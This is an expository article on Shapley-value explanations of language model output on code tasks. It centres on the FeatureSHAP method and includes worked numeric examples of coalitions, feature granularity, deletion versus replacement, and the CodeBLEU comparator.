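# Shapley-value explanations of language model output on code tasks: faithfulness to the model and usefulness to developers

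## What a Shapley attribution says about a model's output

A Shapley-value attribution is a set of scores that divides the credit for a model's output among the parts of its input, with one score per part. A larger score means that the output depends more on that part. The rule for dividing the credit comes from cooperative game theory, which studies how players might share what they earn together. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. Machine-learning researchers later adopted it to explain the predictions of statistical models, and more recently they have applied it to large language models.

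A developer who gets code from a language model sees the request and the result but nothing in between. *Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) says the developer must then either trust the code blindly or check all of it and lose much of the time the model saved. The paper's method, FeatureSHAP, uses Shapley values to give the developer some evidence for making that choice. The paper tests it on two tasks, with single Python functions and with models that are small or old by late-2026 standards (Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4.1-nano).

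One of the tasks is code generation, which means writing code from a description. Suppose a developer asks for a Python function with the words "Sort these file names, ignore case, use descending order." A model might return this:

```python
def sort_names(names):
    return sorted(names, key=str.lower, reverse=True)
```

The other task, code summarization, runs in the opposite direction. Here the input is a function:

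```python
def total_size(paths):
    sizes = [os.path.getsize(p) for p in paths]
    return sum(sizes)
```

and the output is a sentence, such as "Returns the combined size of a list of files in bytes." An attribution for the sorting function scores the parts of the request. An attribution for the summary scores the lines of `total_size`.

### From an input to a game

The players in the game are features, the parts of the input that each receive a score. In the sorting request, the natural features are the task itself, the instruction to ignore case, and the instruction about order. For `total_size`, they could be the signature and the two statements below it, which is roughly how FeatureSHAP divides a function.

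A coalition is any subset of the features that stays in the input while the others are absent. Three features make eight coalitions, including the empty and full ones, and *n* features make 2ⁿ. For each coalition, the model runs on the remaining text and produces a new output. For instance, without its middle line, `total_size` returns the sum of an undefined `sizes`, and the model may well write a vaguer summary that doesn't mention files.

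A value function then turns each new output into a number, the coalition's payoff. For language models the usual payoff is similarity to the original output:

$$v(S) = \text{sim}\big(M(S),\, M(N)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the full set of features, $S$ is a coalition, and $M(S)$ is the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. *TokenSHAP* (Horovicz and Goldshmidt, 2024) measures similarity by the overlap in vocabulary between two responses, with more weight on rare words. FeatureSHAP uses the same scheme with similarity measures designed for code and for prose. If identical outputs score 1, the full coalition always has a payoff of 1, because the original output is compared with itself.

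Shapley values can also be computed with a different payoff, which changes what the scores mean. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* takes the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" and uses the log probability of the next token (a word or a fragment of one) being "No" as the payoff. A positive score means that an input token made "No" more likely, and a negative score means less likely. Explaining a whole reply this way requires a score for every pair of input and output tokens, so eight input tokens and six output tokens need 48 scores. A similarity payoff reduces the whole reply to one number, which keeps the explanation short but doesn't show a developer which line of the generated code a given instruction affected.

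*Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (Mesa-Cucalon, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same formula with another payoff to models that answer questions about images. The payoff measures how far a coalition moves the model toward the answer it would give from the text alone. Readers need to know the payoff before they can interpret an attribution, because a high score here marks an input that pulls the model toward its prior tendencies, while in the sorting example it marks an instruction without which the code would look different.

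### The formula and its axioms

The Shapley value of feature $i$, in a game with $n$ features, is

$$\phi_i(v)=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The bracketed term is the marginal contribution of $i$ to the coalition $S$, which is the payoff with $i$ minus the payoff without it. The sum runs over every coalition that lacks $i$, and the fraction weights each one.

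Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, explain the weights in terms of adding the features to an empty input one at a time, in a random order. Each weight is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ are added before $i$. Of the $n!$ possible orders, $|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!$ satisfy this condition, because the features before $i$ can be arranged in $|S|!$ ways and those after it in $(n-|S|-1)!$ ways. The Shapley value is therefore the average difference that a feature makes when it is added. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, similarly described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". The random order is used only in the calculation, and the pieces of text that remain in the prompt keep their original sequence.

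The reason to choose this average among the many possible ones is that it satisfies a few axioms, which are conditions that a fair division should meet.

- Efficiency: the scores add up to the whole gain from the empty input to the full one, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)-v(\emptyset)$.
- Symmetry: two features that make the same difference to every coalition get the same score. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S\cup\{j\})$ for every $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i=\phi_j$.
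- Null player: a feature that never makes a difference gets zero. If $v(S\cup\{i\})=v(S)$ for every $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i=0$.

Shapley's proof also assumes linearity. If the payoff is the average of two similarity measures, each feature's score must be the average of its scores under those measures. The formula above is the only rule that satisfies all four conditions for every possible game.

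A part of the prompt is a null player only if it makes no difference to the output in any coalition, not just in the full input. Suppose a prompt asks for descending order twice, in different words. Deleting either sentence may leave the code unchanged because the other still asks for descending order. But each sentence makes a difference in coalitions that lack the other, so neither is a null player and the two share the credit.

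Language models fit the theory imperfectly in two places. First, textbook games assume that the empty coalition has a value of zero. *llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) points out that an empty prompt is still a valid input, and that the model's reply to it may slightly resemble the original output. The paper therefore measures gains from $v(\emptyset)$, as the efficiency condition above does.

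Shapley values assume one fixed payoff per coalition, but language models usually pick their words partly at random, so the same input can yield different outputs. The efficiency axiom relies on a sum in which the payoff of each intermediate coalition is added once and subtracted once, and so cancels. If the model runs afresh each time, the two payoffs may differ, and Naudot and colleagues show that the scores can then fail to add up as the axiom requires. They restore the cancellation by storing one output per coalition and reusing it, though the stored output may still be an unusual one.

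### The sorting request, worked in full

The features of the sorting request are T (sort these file names), I (ignore case) and D (descending order). The payoffs below are invented, but they follow a pattern one might expect from a real model.

| Features present | Payoff |
|---|---|
| none | 0.1 |
| T | 0.6 |
| I | 0.2 |
| D | 0.2 |
| T, I | 0.8 |
| T, D | 0.8 |
| I, D | 0.2 |
| T, I, D | 1.0 |

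With the task alone, the model produces a function close to its original one. Either instruction without the task helps very little, and both instructions together help no more than one, because the model has nothing to sort.

There are six orders in which the features can arrive. In each, a feature earns the rise in payoff at the moment it joins.

| Order of arrival | T earns | I earns | D earns |
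|---|---|---|---|
| T, I, D | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| T, D, I | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| I, T, D | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| I, D, T | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| D, T, I | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| D, I, T | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.633 | 0.133 | 0.133 |

The formula gives the same result with less writing. T joins the empty coalition in a third of the orders, joins I alone in a sixth, joins D alone in a sixth, and comes last in a third:

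$$\phi_T=\tfrac13(0.6-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.8-0.2)+\tfrac16(0.8-0.2)+\tfrac13(1.0-0.2)=0.633$$

For I the corresponding sum is

$$\phi_I=\tfrac13(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac16(0.8-0.6)+\tfrac16(0.2-0.2)+\tfrac13(1.0-0.8)=0.133$$

D and I get the same score, as symmetry requires, because swapping them leaves every payoff in the table unchanged. The three scores sum to 0.9, the full prompt's payoff of 1.0 minus the empty prompt's payoff of 0.1.

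The same example illustrates why the axioms allow only one answer. Subtract the starting 0.1 from every payoff. T alone is then worth 0.5, and I and D are worth 0.1 each. T and I together are worth 0.7, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate worths, and the same is true of T and D. I and D together are worth 0.1, which is 0.1 less than the sum of their separate worths. All three together are worth 0.9, which is 0.1 more than the sum of the separate worths and the pair differences. Each difference belongs to one group of features. The null-player axiom gives features outside the group no share of it, efficiency and symmetry split it equally within the group, and linearity allows the shares to be added up. T therefore gets 0.5 on its own, 0.05 from each of its two pairs and 0.033 from the trio, for a total of 0.633. Sarpong and Commey sketch the general proof, which follows these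 steps for any number of features.

Tools usually rescale the scores to sum to one. Here that gives about 70 percent for T and 15 percent each for I and D. Percentages are easier to read, but they don't show the size of the total. A prompt whose three features together moved the payoff by only 0.09 could have the same percentages, even though its output hardly depended on any of them.

The scores also obscure how features work together. If they described the game completely, the payoff of any coalition would be 0.1 plus its members' scores. That sum is 0.367 for I and D together, but their actual payoff is 0.2. For T alone, the sum is 0.733 and the actual payoff is 0.6. Deleting the task from the full prompt lowers the payoff by 0.8, which is more than the task's score of 0.633. Venkatasubramanian, Friedler and their co-authors treat Shapley values as an additive approximation to a game and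 measure the approximation's error. There will nearly always be some error in a request like this one, where the instructions mean little without the task.

### What SHAP added

Most uses of Shapley values in machine learning are called SHAP, short for "Shapley additive explanations", a name from *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017). Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko had already used Shapley values to divide individual predictions among input features, with random samples to avoid going through every subset.

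Lundberg and Lee's contribution was partly to tidy up a crowded field. They noticed that six existing explanation methods all produce the same kind of object, a sum with one term per feature:

$$g(z')=\phi_0+\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i z'_i$$

Each $z'_i$ is 1 if feature $i$ is present and 0 if it is absent, $M$ is the number of features, and $\phi_0$ is the baseline. They then required three properties. Local accuracy means that the sum equals the model's prediction for the input being explained. Missingness means that an absent feature has a score of zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every context, its score does not fall. Their theorem states that, once the meaning of "absent" is fixed, Shapley values are the only scores of this form with all three properties. LIME, a popular rival, fits a simple model to predictions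 on altered copies of the input. Its weights were heuristic, so its scores could violate local accuracy or consistency. With different weights, the same kind of fit recovers Shapley values, and Kernel SHAP uses this to estimate them with fewer runs of the model.

The paper also proposed a particular value function: the model's prediction given the known features, averaged over the possible values of the unknown ones. Sarpong and Commey stress that the theorem does not determine this choice, and they show how much it can change the attribution with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. If absent inputs are set to 0, the two inputs share the credit equally. If the starting point is (1, 0) instead, the second input gets all the credit, although the model and its prediction are the same.

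TokenSHAP and FeatureSHAP take their name and their averaging over coalitions from Lundberg and Lee's SHAP, but they use a different value function. They delete text instead of averaging over possible replacements, and they score the similarity between two outputs instead of a numerical prediction. Theorems about SHAP therefore apply to the game these methods define, which may or may not accurately represent how the model treats ordinary prompts.

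### One input, and one output that may be wrong

The 70 percent for T applies to one request and one generated function, so it does not mean that the model's output generally depends more on tasks than on constraints. Vitale and colleagues note that rewording the prompt, reordering it or adding another element can change the scores, because each feature's score depends on the other features in the prompt.

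A Shapley attribution also doesn't show whether the code works. Suppose the model had answered the request with the wrong function, one that sorts files by size from largest to smallest. That function would be the original output, and every coalition would be scored by how closely its output resembled it. The full prompt would still have a payoff of 1.0, and the other seven payoffs could be the same as before, as could the attribution. Vitale and colleagues therefore ran no test cases on the code they explained. They also rejected "passes the tests" as a payoff because if the original function and the functions from the altered prompts all fail, every coalition scores 0 and there is no credit to divide.

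The scores may still be statistically linked to mistakes. Mesa-Cucalon and colleagues also use a payoff that needs no correct answers. They combined the scores into one measure of how heavily a model relied on text over image, and accuracy fell from 96 percent in the least text-driven tenth of cases to 15 percent in the most text-driven tenth. However, their benchmark was designed to detect that reliance. For generated code, such a link would need to be shown by experiment, because it does not follow from the formula.

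### Faithful, plausible, useful

Research on explanations has often conflated different senses in which an explanation can be good. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people. An attribution is faithful if its scores match the features' real influence on the output. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this testable by requiring that scores predict the effects of changing the input, and that the changes stay within what the model was trained on. Usefulness is how much an explanation improves what a developer does, such as accepting right outputs and rejecting wrong ones.

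An explanation can easily be plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a program trained on explanations written by people. It learns to produce convincing reasons for a model's decisions, but those reasons may have played no part in them. They consider this potentially the worst case when the stakes are high, as when a judge relies on a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. A milder case would be an explanation of the sorting function that highlights "descending order" because `reverse=True` appears in the code. The highlight looks right, but it is false if the model writes `reverse=True` whether or not the request mentions an order.

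If deleting a stray example file name from the prompt changes the generated function completely, while deleting the instruction to ignore case hardly changes it, a faithful attribution would put most of the credit on the file name. Many developers would take that for a fault in the explanation, but it correctly describes the model's behavior and may be a valuable warning.

An explanation can also be useful without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heat map, a colored overlay on the input text, that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Conversely, the attribution for the function that sorts by size might be entirely faithful and look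 sensible but not help a developer notice the mistake.

So people's opinions cannot establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if people understood the model well enough to judge, they would not need the explanation. In the FeatureSHAP study, Vitale and colleagues asked 37 participants whether the most strongly highlighted features were also the most important ones behind the output, and reported the answers as ratings of faithfulness. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, these are ratings of plausibility. The usefulness ratings record whether participants felt that the highlighting helped, not whether they made better decisions. Vitale and colleagues acknowledge that their assessment rests on practitioners' perceptions, and they do not claim that the scores match the model's internal decision process.

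## Dividing a prompt or a program into features

The Shapley formula does not determine what the features are. The sorting request had three features, but it could equally be divided into nine words, or into a task and a block of constraints. Because the features are the players, each division is a different game with its own coalitions and scores. The choice of features therefore has to come before any decision about how to remove text or estimate the values.

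Merging I and D into one feature, C ("ignore case, use descending order"), changes the scores slightly. The earlier payoffs still hold: 0.1 for the empty prompt, 0.6 for T, 0.2 for C and 1.0 for both. Two players can arrive in only two orders, so

$$\phi_T=\tfrac12(0.6-0.1)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.2)=0.65,\qquad \phi_C=\tfrac12(0.2-0.1)+\tfrac12(1.0-0.6)=0.25$$

I and D have a combined score of 0.267 as separate features but 0.25 as one feature, and T's score rises by the remaining 0.017. The scores change because the three features produce an extra 0.1 only when all are present, and Shapley values divide it equally among the features. I and D therefore receive two thirds of it when separate and half when grouped. Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) proved in *groupShapley* that a group's score equals the sum of its members' scores if the model's prediction is a sum of separate terms, one per group,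 and the groups are statistically independent. The first condition fails when the instructions mean little without the task.

Merging features can also change their ranking. Suppose a longer prompt has a task with a Shapley value of 0.3 and five constraints with values of 0.1 each, and none of them interact. The task ranks first. If we merge the constraints into one feature, that feature ranks first with a value of 0.5, although the model behaves as before.

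The clearest measurements of this sensitivity come from tables of personal data, not from code. In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) kept an income classifier fixed and changed only how they represented a person's age. When they replaced one person's exact age with one of twelve ranges, age fell from the most important feature to the fifth most important. In some other cases, its rank moved by as many as 20 places. They changed how a feature was encoded, not how the input was divided into features, but both choices come before the Shapley calculation and can change its result.

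### Tokens, syntax, requirements and hand-drawn groups

Using tokens as features gives the finest detail and requires no judgment about where to divide the text, because the model's tokenizer has already divided it. In *TokenShapley* (2025), token-level scores were better at tracing parts of an answer to their sources than a method that compares whole sentences, by more than ten percentage points. The two methods also differ in other ways, so the gain may not all come from using tokens.

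Token-level scores are often too detailed for developers. Vitale and colleagues show a prompt in which the scores are spread over fragments of words, so that no requirement stands out. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) maps tokens to programming categories for much the same reason. Token boundaries also generally don't line up with the units of a program's syntax, as Esmaeili notes in *TokenScope* (2026). Dividing the text into tokens also creates more features, and each added feature doubles the number of coalitions.

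*SyntaxShap* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2024) keeps words as the features but uses grammar to restrict the coalitions. It starts from a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "Sort the names alphabetically", "Sort" is at the top, "names" and "alphabetically" are on the second level, and "the" is on the third. A permitted coalition contains every word above some level, any selection of the words on that level, and nothing below it. To score "names", SyntaxShap adds it to the empty coalition, to "Sort", and to "Sort" with "alphabetically", then averages the three changes. An ordinary Shapley calculation would use all eight coalitions of the other three words.

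As defined, SyntaxShap treats every word as a player with its own score and restricts only which coalitions it considers, although Vitale and colleagues describe it as treating a phrase such as "descending order" as a single unit. Restricting the coalitions means that the method does not satisfy the efficiency axiom, so the scores need not add up to the total gain.

Whether the restriction makes the scores more faithful seems to depend on the model. Amara and colleagues kept only the top-scoring half of the words in each sentence and measured how much the probabilities of the ten most likely next tokens changed, where a smaller change is better. On one set of general factual sentences, SyntaxShap scored 0.638 with Mistral 7B, against 0.786 for ordinary Shapley values estimated by sampling. With the older GPT-2, SyntaxShap did worse, scoring 0.350 against 0.283. The method explains only the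 next token and depends on a parser that sometimes gets the grammar wrong. It handles one English sentence at a time, so it cannot divide a Python function.

Programming languages have a much less ambiguous grammar than natural languages. Esmaeili's tool groups generated code into tokens, expressions, statements, lines and blocks. Expressions often correspond to single logical decisions, statements to steps the program executes, and lines to what developers look at when debugging. The tool summarizes measurements such as the model's confidence in each token, so a user can switch levels without running the model again. Shapley values generally have to be recomputed for each level, because the sum of the scores of a statement's tokens does not generally equal the score the statement would get as a single player.

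FeatureSHAP divides prompts into requirements and code into statements. The main argument for this is that a developer can reword a requirement or check a statement, but can do little with half a word. For a division to be valid, Vitale and colleagues require that the features cover the whole input without overlapping, that they leave its text unchanged, and that each be a coherent unit for the task. If features overlapped, it would be unclear whether to keep a word that belongs to two of them when only one is absent.

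A user can also set the feature boundaries by hand. *CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that starts from words, sentences or paragraphs and lets the user make any phrase a separate feature. In the paper's example, a user asked GPT-4o-mini whether to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who doesn't eat raw meat. Sentence-level scores identified the two relevant sentences but didn't show whether the model's answer depended on tartare being the only dish. When the user separated phrases such as "signature and only dish", those phrases scored highly.

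The finer division also raised the explanation's fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96. CafGa measures fidelity by deleting or restoring the highest-scoring text first and recording how quickly the model's prediction changes as the share of affected words grows. This measure favors small features because they can isolate a decisive phrase from the filler around it. Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that the test is somewhat circular, since they also compute the scores by removing text.

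In their user study, ten people divided texts with the tool, and four machine-learning experts then compared the resulting explanations with ones from two automatic methods. The experts preferred the hand-divided versions 64 percent of the time. This is some evidence that people like groups drawn by other people, but the study was small, included no code, and measured which explanation seemed most helpful. People may also draw the boundaries around what they already expect to matter. The four novices who used the tool rated its ease of use at only 3.0 out of 7 on average.

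The best feature size may also depend on the scoring method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces an AI agent's outputs to earlier parts of a conversation. Sentences generally worked better than words for its method based on the model's attention weights. Words worked better for a method that repeatedly samples pieces of the context, but they required far more runs. Neither method computes Shapley values, so these results don't show which size is best for FeatureSHAP.

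### How FeatureSHAP divides its inputs

FeatureSHAP uses another language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to divide prompts into features. The input is a docstring, a plain-language description of what a function should do. GPT-4.1-mini receives the docstring with instructions and three examples divided by hand. It must return a numbered list of exact substrings of the docstring, including spaces and line breaks. FeatureSHAP then joins the substrings in order and checks that the result matches the docstring exactly.

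The check detects paraphrases, omissions and additions but not misplaced boundaries, so a docstring split into single letters would still pass.

For code, FeatureSHAP uses Tree-sitter to parse the source into a syntax tree, then records where in the file the function's declaration and each top-level statement in its body begin. It cuts the text at those positions, so each feature runs from the start of the declaration or a statement to the start of the next statement, and the last runs to the end of the function. This gives `total_size` the three features named earlier.

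Because a feature ends where the next statement begins, it includes that statement's indentation. Deleting the line that builds `sizes` leaves a correctly indented function, but deleting the signature leaves an indented `return` line with no enclosing function. The parser always divides a given function the same way, but the prompt splitter is a language model and might not be consistent, so Vitale and colleagues tested only the prompt splitter.

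### Testing the prompt splitter

They ran the splitter ten times on each prompt in BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 Python programming tasks. A prompt's stability ratio is the share of runs that produced its most common division. The mean was 0.86 and the median 1.0, so the splitter divided at least half of the prompts the same way every time. The minimum was 0.2, which means that the most common division appeared only twice and the ten runs produced at least five different divisions. Two developers who asked for an explanation of the same output could therefore receive scores for different features.

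The ratio counts moving a boundary by one word the same as a completely different division, so its low values may exaggerate the problem. Saving the first division and reusing it would keep repeated explanations comparable, but it would not improve the division itself.

To evaluate the splitter, one researcher divided 400 randomly chosen prompts by hand, and the team compared the splitter's boundaries with that researcher's. They used two standard measures, Pk and WindowDiff, which both slide a window of length *k* along the text, where *k* is half the average feature length in the human division. Pk is the share of windows whose two ends fall in the same feature in one division but in different features in the other. WindowDiff is the share of windows in which the two divisions have different numbers of boundaries. On both measures, zero means perfect agreement.

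Suppose a person divides a 12-word prompt after the fourth and eighth words. The average feature has four words, so *k* is 2 and there are ten windows. The splitter finds both boundaries but adds a third after the ninth word. In the window from word 9 to word 11, the person has no boundary and the splitter has one, which is an error under both measures. In the window from word 8 to word 10, the person has one boundary and the splitter has two. This is an error under WindowDiff but not under Pk, because both divisions put words 8 and 10 in different features. Pk is therefore 0.1 and WindowDiff is 0.2.

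| Method | Pk | WindowDiff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini splitter | 0.121 | 0.128 |
| Cutting at sentence ends | 0.259 | 0.281 |

The language model disagreed with the human division less than half as often as the simple rule did. Its score of 0.121 is hard to judge in absolute terms because there was only one annotator, so there is no way to tell how far two careful people would differ on the same prompts. If they typically differed by 0.12, the splitter would be about as good as a person, and if they differed by 0.03, it would be noticeably worse. Vitale and colleagues accept that other annotators might choose different but equally valid boundaries. They also warn that the model being explained may rely on statistical cues that don't follow these boundaries, and agreement with a human reader cannot rule that out.

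### Fragments and oversized statements

One of the three examples used to instruct the splitter divides a docstring poorly. The docstring describes a function that searches JSON files for a string, and the example splits it into nine features, one of which is just "Note that: ". That phrase contains no instruction, so its score will probably be close to zero, and the developer learns nothing from it.

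Another cut in the same example could do more harm because it separates "The function should output with:" from the description of the list to return. If the requirement affects the model's output only when both parts are present, they will share its credit, and each will look less important than the requirement as a whole. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (2023), which describes a software library for attributions, suggests grouping related parts of a prompt, such as a city and its state, and removing them together. The same reasoning applies to a heading and the text it introduces.

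With code, the opposite problem can arise. FeatureSHAP cuts only between top-level statements, so a loop is one feature however long it is:

```python
def largest_file(folder):
    best, best_size = None, -1
    for name in os.listdir(folder):
        if name.startswith("."):
            continue
        path = os.path.join(folder, name)
        size = os.path.getsize(path)
        if size > best_size:
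            best, best_size = path, size
    return best
```

Suppose a model summarizes this function as "Returns the path of the largest file in a folder." The summary leaves out that the function skips names beginning with a dot, which are hidden files on many systems. The loop would probably get a high score because it contains the size comparison. A developer who saw the loop highlighted might conclude that the model had taken all of it into account. Only a separate score for the `startswith` check could show that it had little influence on the summary. If the whole body sat inside a `try` block, the function would have only two features, the signature and the `try` block.

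The Owen value, a relative of the Shapley value, can divide a group's score among its members without changing the group's total. *Why Groups Matter* (Chen, Chen and Ye, 2024) gives the formula, which amounts to averaging only over the orders in which a group's members are added one after another. For the sorting request, I and D are added consecutively in four of the six orders. I's contributions in those orders are 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.0, which average 0.125. D's average is also 0.125, and the two sum to 0.25, the score of the merged feature C. For `largest_file`, the same method could score the statements inside the loop separately without changing the loop's total, but it would require more runs of the model.

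### Choosing a granularity

Vitale and colleagues say that finding the best granularity is an open challenge and suggest that developers could define their own features, for instance by grouping a prompt into setup, core logic and edge cases. Jullum and colleagues likewise see no gold standard for grouping and recommend considering several explanations of the same prediction.

1. Start with the smallest part that someone might act on. For a prompt this is usually one requirement, and for a function it is one statement, including statements inside a loop if the summary should mention them.
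2. Join headings to the text they introduce, and join pieces that make no sense apart. Keep two requirements separate if the point is to compare them.
3. Check that the pieces reproduce the input exactly, then save the division before looking at any scores. Hwang and colleagues show that a lender could hide the influence of age by picking a convenient representation, and a developer could do the same by accident.
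4. Compute the attribution. If one large feature takes most of the credit, divide it further. Look inside other large features too, if they contain something the output should reflect. Boyle and colleagues point out that an automatic method that refines only the top-scoring group can miss important details elsewhere.
5. Repeat the calculation with a second reasonable division. Where the boundaries differ, add up the scores within the same stretch of text and compare the rankings. Small differences in the totals are normal, as the merged sorting request showed.
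6. Run the first division again as well, with fresh model outputs and fresh samples if the method uses them. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026), a study of numerical data, treats any change smaller than the variation between repeated runs as no evidence of an effect.

In the sorting request, the task ranks first with either division, so that result doesn't depend on which of the two is used. The merged version cannot confirm that the two constraints matter equally, because it gives them a single score. Testing this would require a second division that keeps them separate, perhaps one that splits the task instead. If the top feature changes more between reasonable divisions than between repeated runs, the developer should not rely on the ranking and should check the competing parts directly.

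## Removing features and scoring the change in output

Once the feature boundaries are fixed, the method has to generate an output for every coalition it uses and score each one. This requires choosing what to put in place of an absent feature and how to compare the new output with the original. FeatureSHAP uses a modifier for the first and a comparator for the second, and a user can replace either component without changing the Shapley formula.

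### Deleting or replacing

FeatureSHAP deletes absent features. Vitale and colleagues argue that deletion is the best fit because Shapley values concern the presence and absence of features. They concede that the shortened inputs may lie partly outside the model's training distribution, but say that all methods of this kind share the problem.

How much this matters depends on the feature. The sorting request without "ignore case" is one that a developer might well have typed. Without its task it reads "ignore case, use descending order", and a chat model may ask what it should sort. Source code suffers more. Of the eight coalitions for `total_size`, only two contain a function that runs without an error: the full one and the one that lacks the `return` line. The others have no signature, no body or an undefined name. For example, deleting the middle line leaves this:

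```python
def total_size(paths):
    return sum(sizes)
```

With the line deleted, a model might summarize the function as "Fails because `sizes` is not defined." This is far from the original summary because the deletion removed the information that the function deals with file sizes and also created a bug, which the model reported. A developer who wants to know how the line influenced the original summary is interested only in the effect of the lost information.

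Replacing the line can help separate the two effects. Suppose `sizes = get_values(paths)` takes its place, which keeps the function intact but doesn't mention file sizes. Then

$$v_{\text{full}}-v_{\text{deleted}}=\big(v_{\text{full}}-v_{\text{replaced}}\big)+\big(v_{\text{replaced}}-v_{\text{deleted}}\big)$$

In an invented example, the payoff is 1.0 for the full function, 0.7 with a line replaced and 0.3 with that line deleted. Deletion therefore lowers the payoff by 0.7, of which 0.3 comes from the lost information and 0.4 from the effect of broken code on the model. This split is approximate because a different replacement line would give a different payoff.

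In *Do Large Language Models Pay Similar Attention Like Human Programmers*, Kou, Chen and colleagues (2024) also object that SHAP and LIME delete tokens, which can change the meaning or structure of an input. They describe newer methods that fill the gap with a similar word from a masked language model such as BERT, which predicts hidden words from their context. A simpler option is a placeholder. *Text to Text Explanation*, a worked example in the documentation of the SHAP software library, uses "..." for missing text. In Python, "..." is a valid statement, so it can keep a function's syntax intact, although it can't define `sizes`.

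Replacing a word instead of deleting it also causes problems. If the original prompt says "use descending order" and BERT fills the gap in "use ___ order" with "descending", the prompt is unchanged and the word looks irrelevant. If BERT chooses "random", the payoff measures the effect of swapping one instruction for another rather than the effect of removing it. Predicting single words is also a poor fit for FeatureSHAP, whose features are whole requirements and statements.

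The Shapley formula doesn't determine whether absent features should be deleted or replaced, since any fixed rule for them defines a valid game, and Lundberg and Lee's value function averages over replacements. Deletion seems a reasonable default for optional instructions in a prompt. For statements in a program, it would be worth repeating the calculation with replacements that keep the code valid, at least when one statement receives most of the attribution.

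### Comparing two programs with CodeBLEU

For generated code, FeatureSHAP's comparator is CodeBLEU, which Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020) designed to grade a program against a reference solution. In FeatureSHAP the reference is the model's own original output. The score is a weighted sum of four parts:

$$\text{CodeBLEU}=\alpha\,\text{BLEU}+\beta\,\text{BLEU}_{\text{weight}}+\gamma\,\text{Match}_{\text{ast}}+\delta\,\text{Match}_{\text{df}}$$

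- BLEU comes from machine translation. It measures how many of the new program's runs of one to four tokens also occur in the reference, with a penalty if the new program is shorter.
- The weighted match looks at single tokens and gives keywords such as `for` and `return` five times the weight of other tokens.
- The syntax match is the share of subtrees in the reference's syntax tree that also occur in the new program's tree. It ignores names.
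- The data-flow match records which variable each value comes from. It is the share of these links in the reference that also occur in the new program, after renaming all variables to a standard form.

Ren and colleagues weight the four parts of the score equally in their examples, at 0.25 each, but recommend weights of 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4, which agreed slightly better with human ratings. To justify the data-flow part, they change `return y` to `return x` in a function that computes a mean. The edited function still scores 95 out of 100 on BLEU and 100 on syntax match, even though the returned value comes from a different variable.

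The syntax and data-flow matches both divide by counts from the reference alone. A new program that contains everything in the original plus twenty extra lines can therefore get a full score on both, and only the two token-based parts reflect the extra lines.

### Two edits to one function

Suppose a developer asks a model to count the file names with a given ending, to ignore case, and to call the variables `names`, `name`, `ending` and `count`. The model returns:

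```python
def count_matches(names, ending):
    ending = ending.strip().lower()
    count = 0
    for name in names:
        if name.endswith(ending):
            count = count + 1
    return count
```

Suppose also that the model writes the same function without `.lower()` when "ignore case" is removed from the prompt, and changes only the variable names, to `items`, `item`, `suffix` and `total`, when the naming instruction is removed. Removing "ignore case" changes what the function does, so a search for ".TXT" no longer finds "a.txt". Removing the naming instruction doesn't affect the results, at least for callers who pass arguments by position.

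Applying the published definitions by hand, with each name, number and symbol as one token, gives these scores:

| Part of the score | `.lower()` deleted | Variables renamed |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.89 | 0.32 |
| Weighted match | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| Syntax match | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| Data-flow match | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CodeBLEU, equal weights | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| CodeBLEU, recommended weights | 0.85 | 0.91 |

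Deleting `.lower()` removes 4 of 42 tokens and leaves almost every remaining run of tokens intact, so BLEU falls mainly because of the length penalty. The syntax match loses 8 of the 25 subtrees, a large drop for such a small edit, because every subtree that contains the edited line changes, up to the whole function. The data-flow match doesn't change, because the new value of `ending` still comes from the old one and the measure doesn't record how the value is transformed.

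Renaming changes 12 tokens spread over the whole function. Only 5 of its 39 runs of four tokens survive, but its structure is identical.

With equal weights, the harmless edit lowers the score by 0.22 and the harmful one by 0.13, so the naming instruction looks more influential than "ignore case". The recommended weights reverse the order, with drops of 0.09 and 0.15, even though the model's outputs are the same. In a longer function, deleting one call would usually lower the score even less, because the surrounding code would match.

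### Does CodeBLEU track what programs do?

Ren and colleagues reported correlations of 0.97 to 0.98 between CodeBLEU and programmers' ratings, but they used average scores for only three or four systems per task, and plain BLEU reached 0.92 to 0.97. These correlations are weak evidence that CodeBLEU can rank two versions of the same function.

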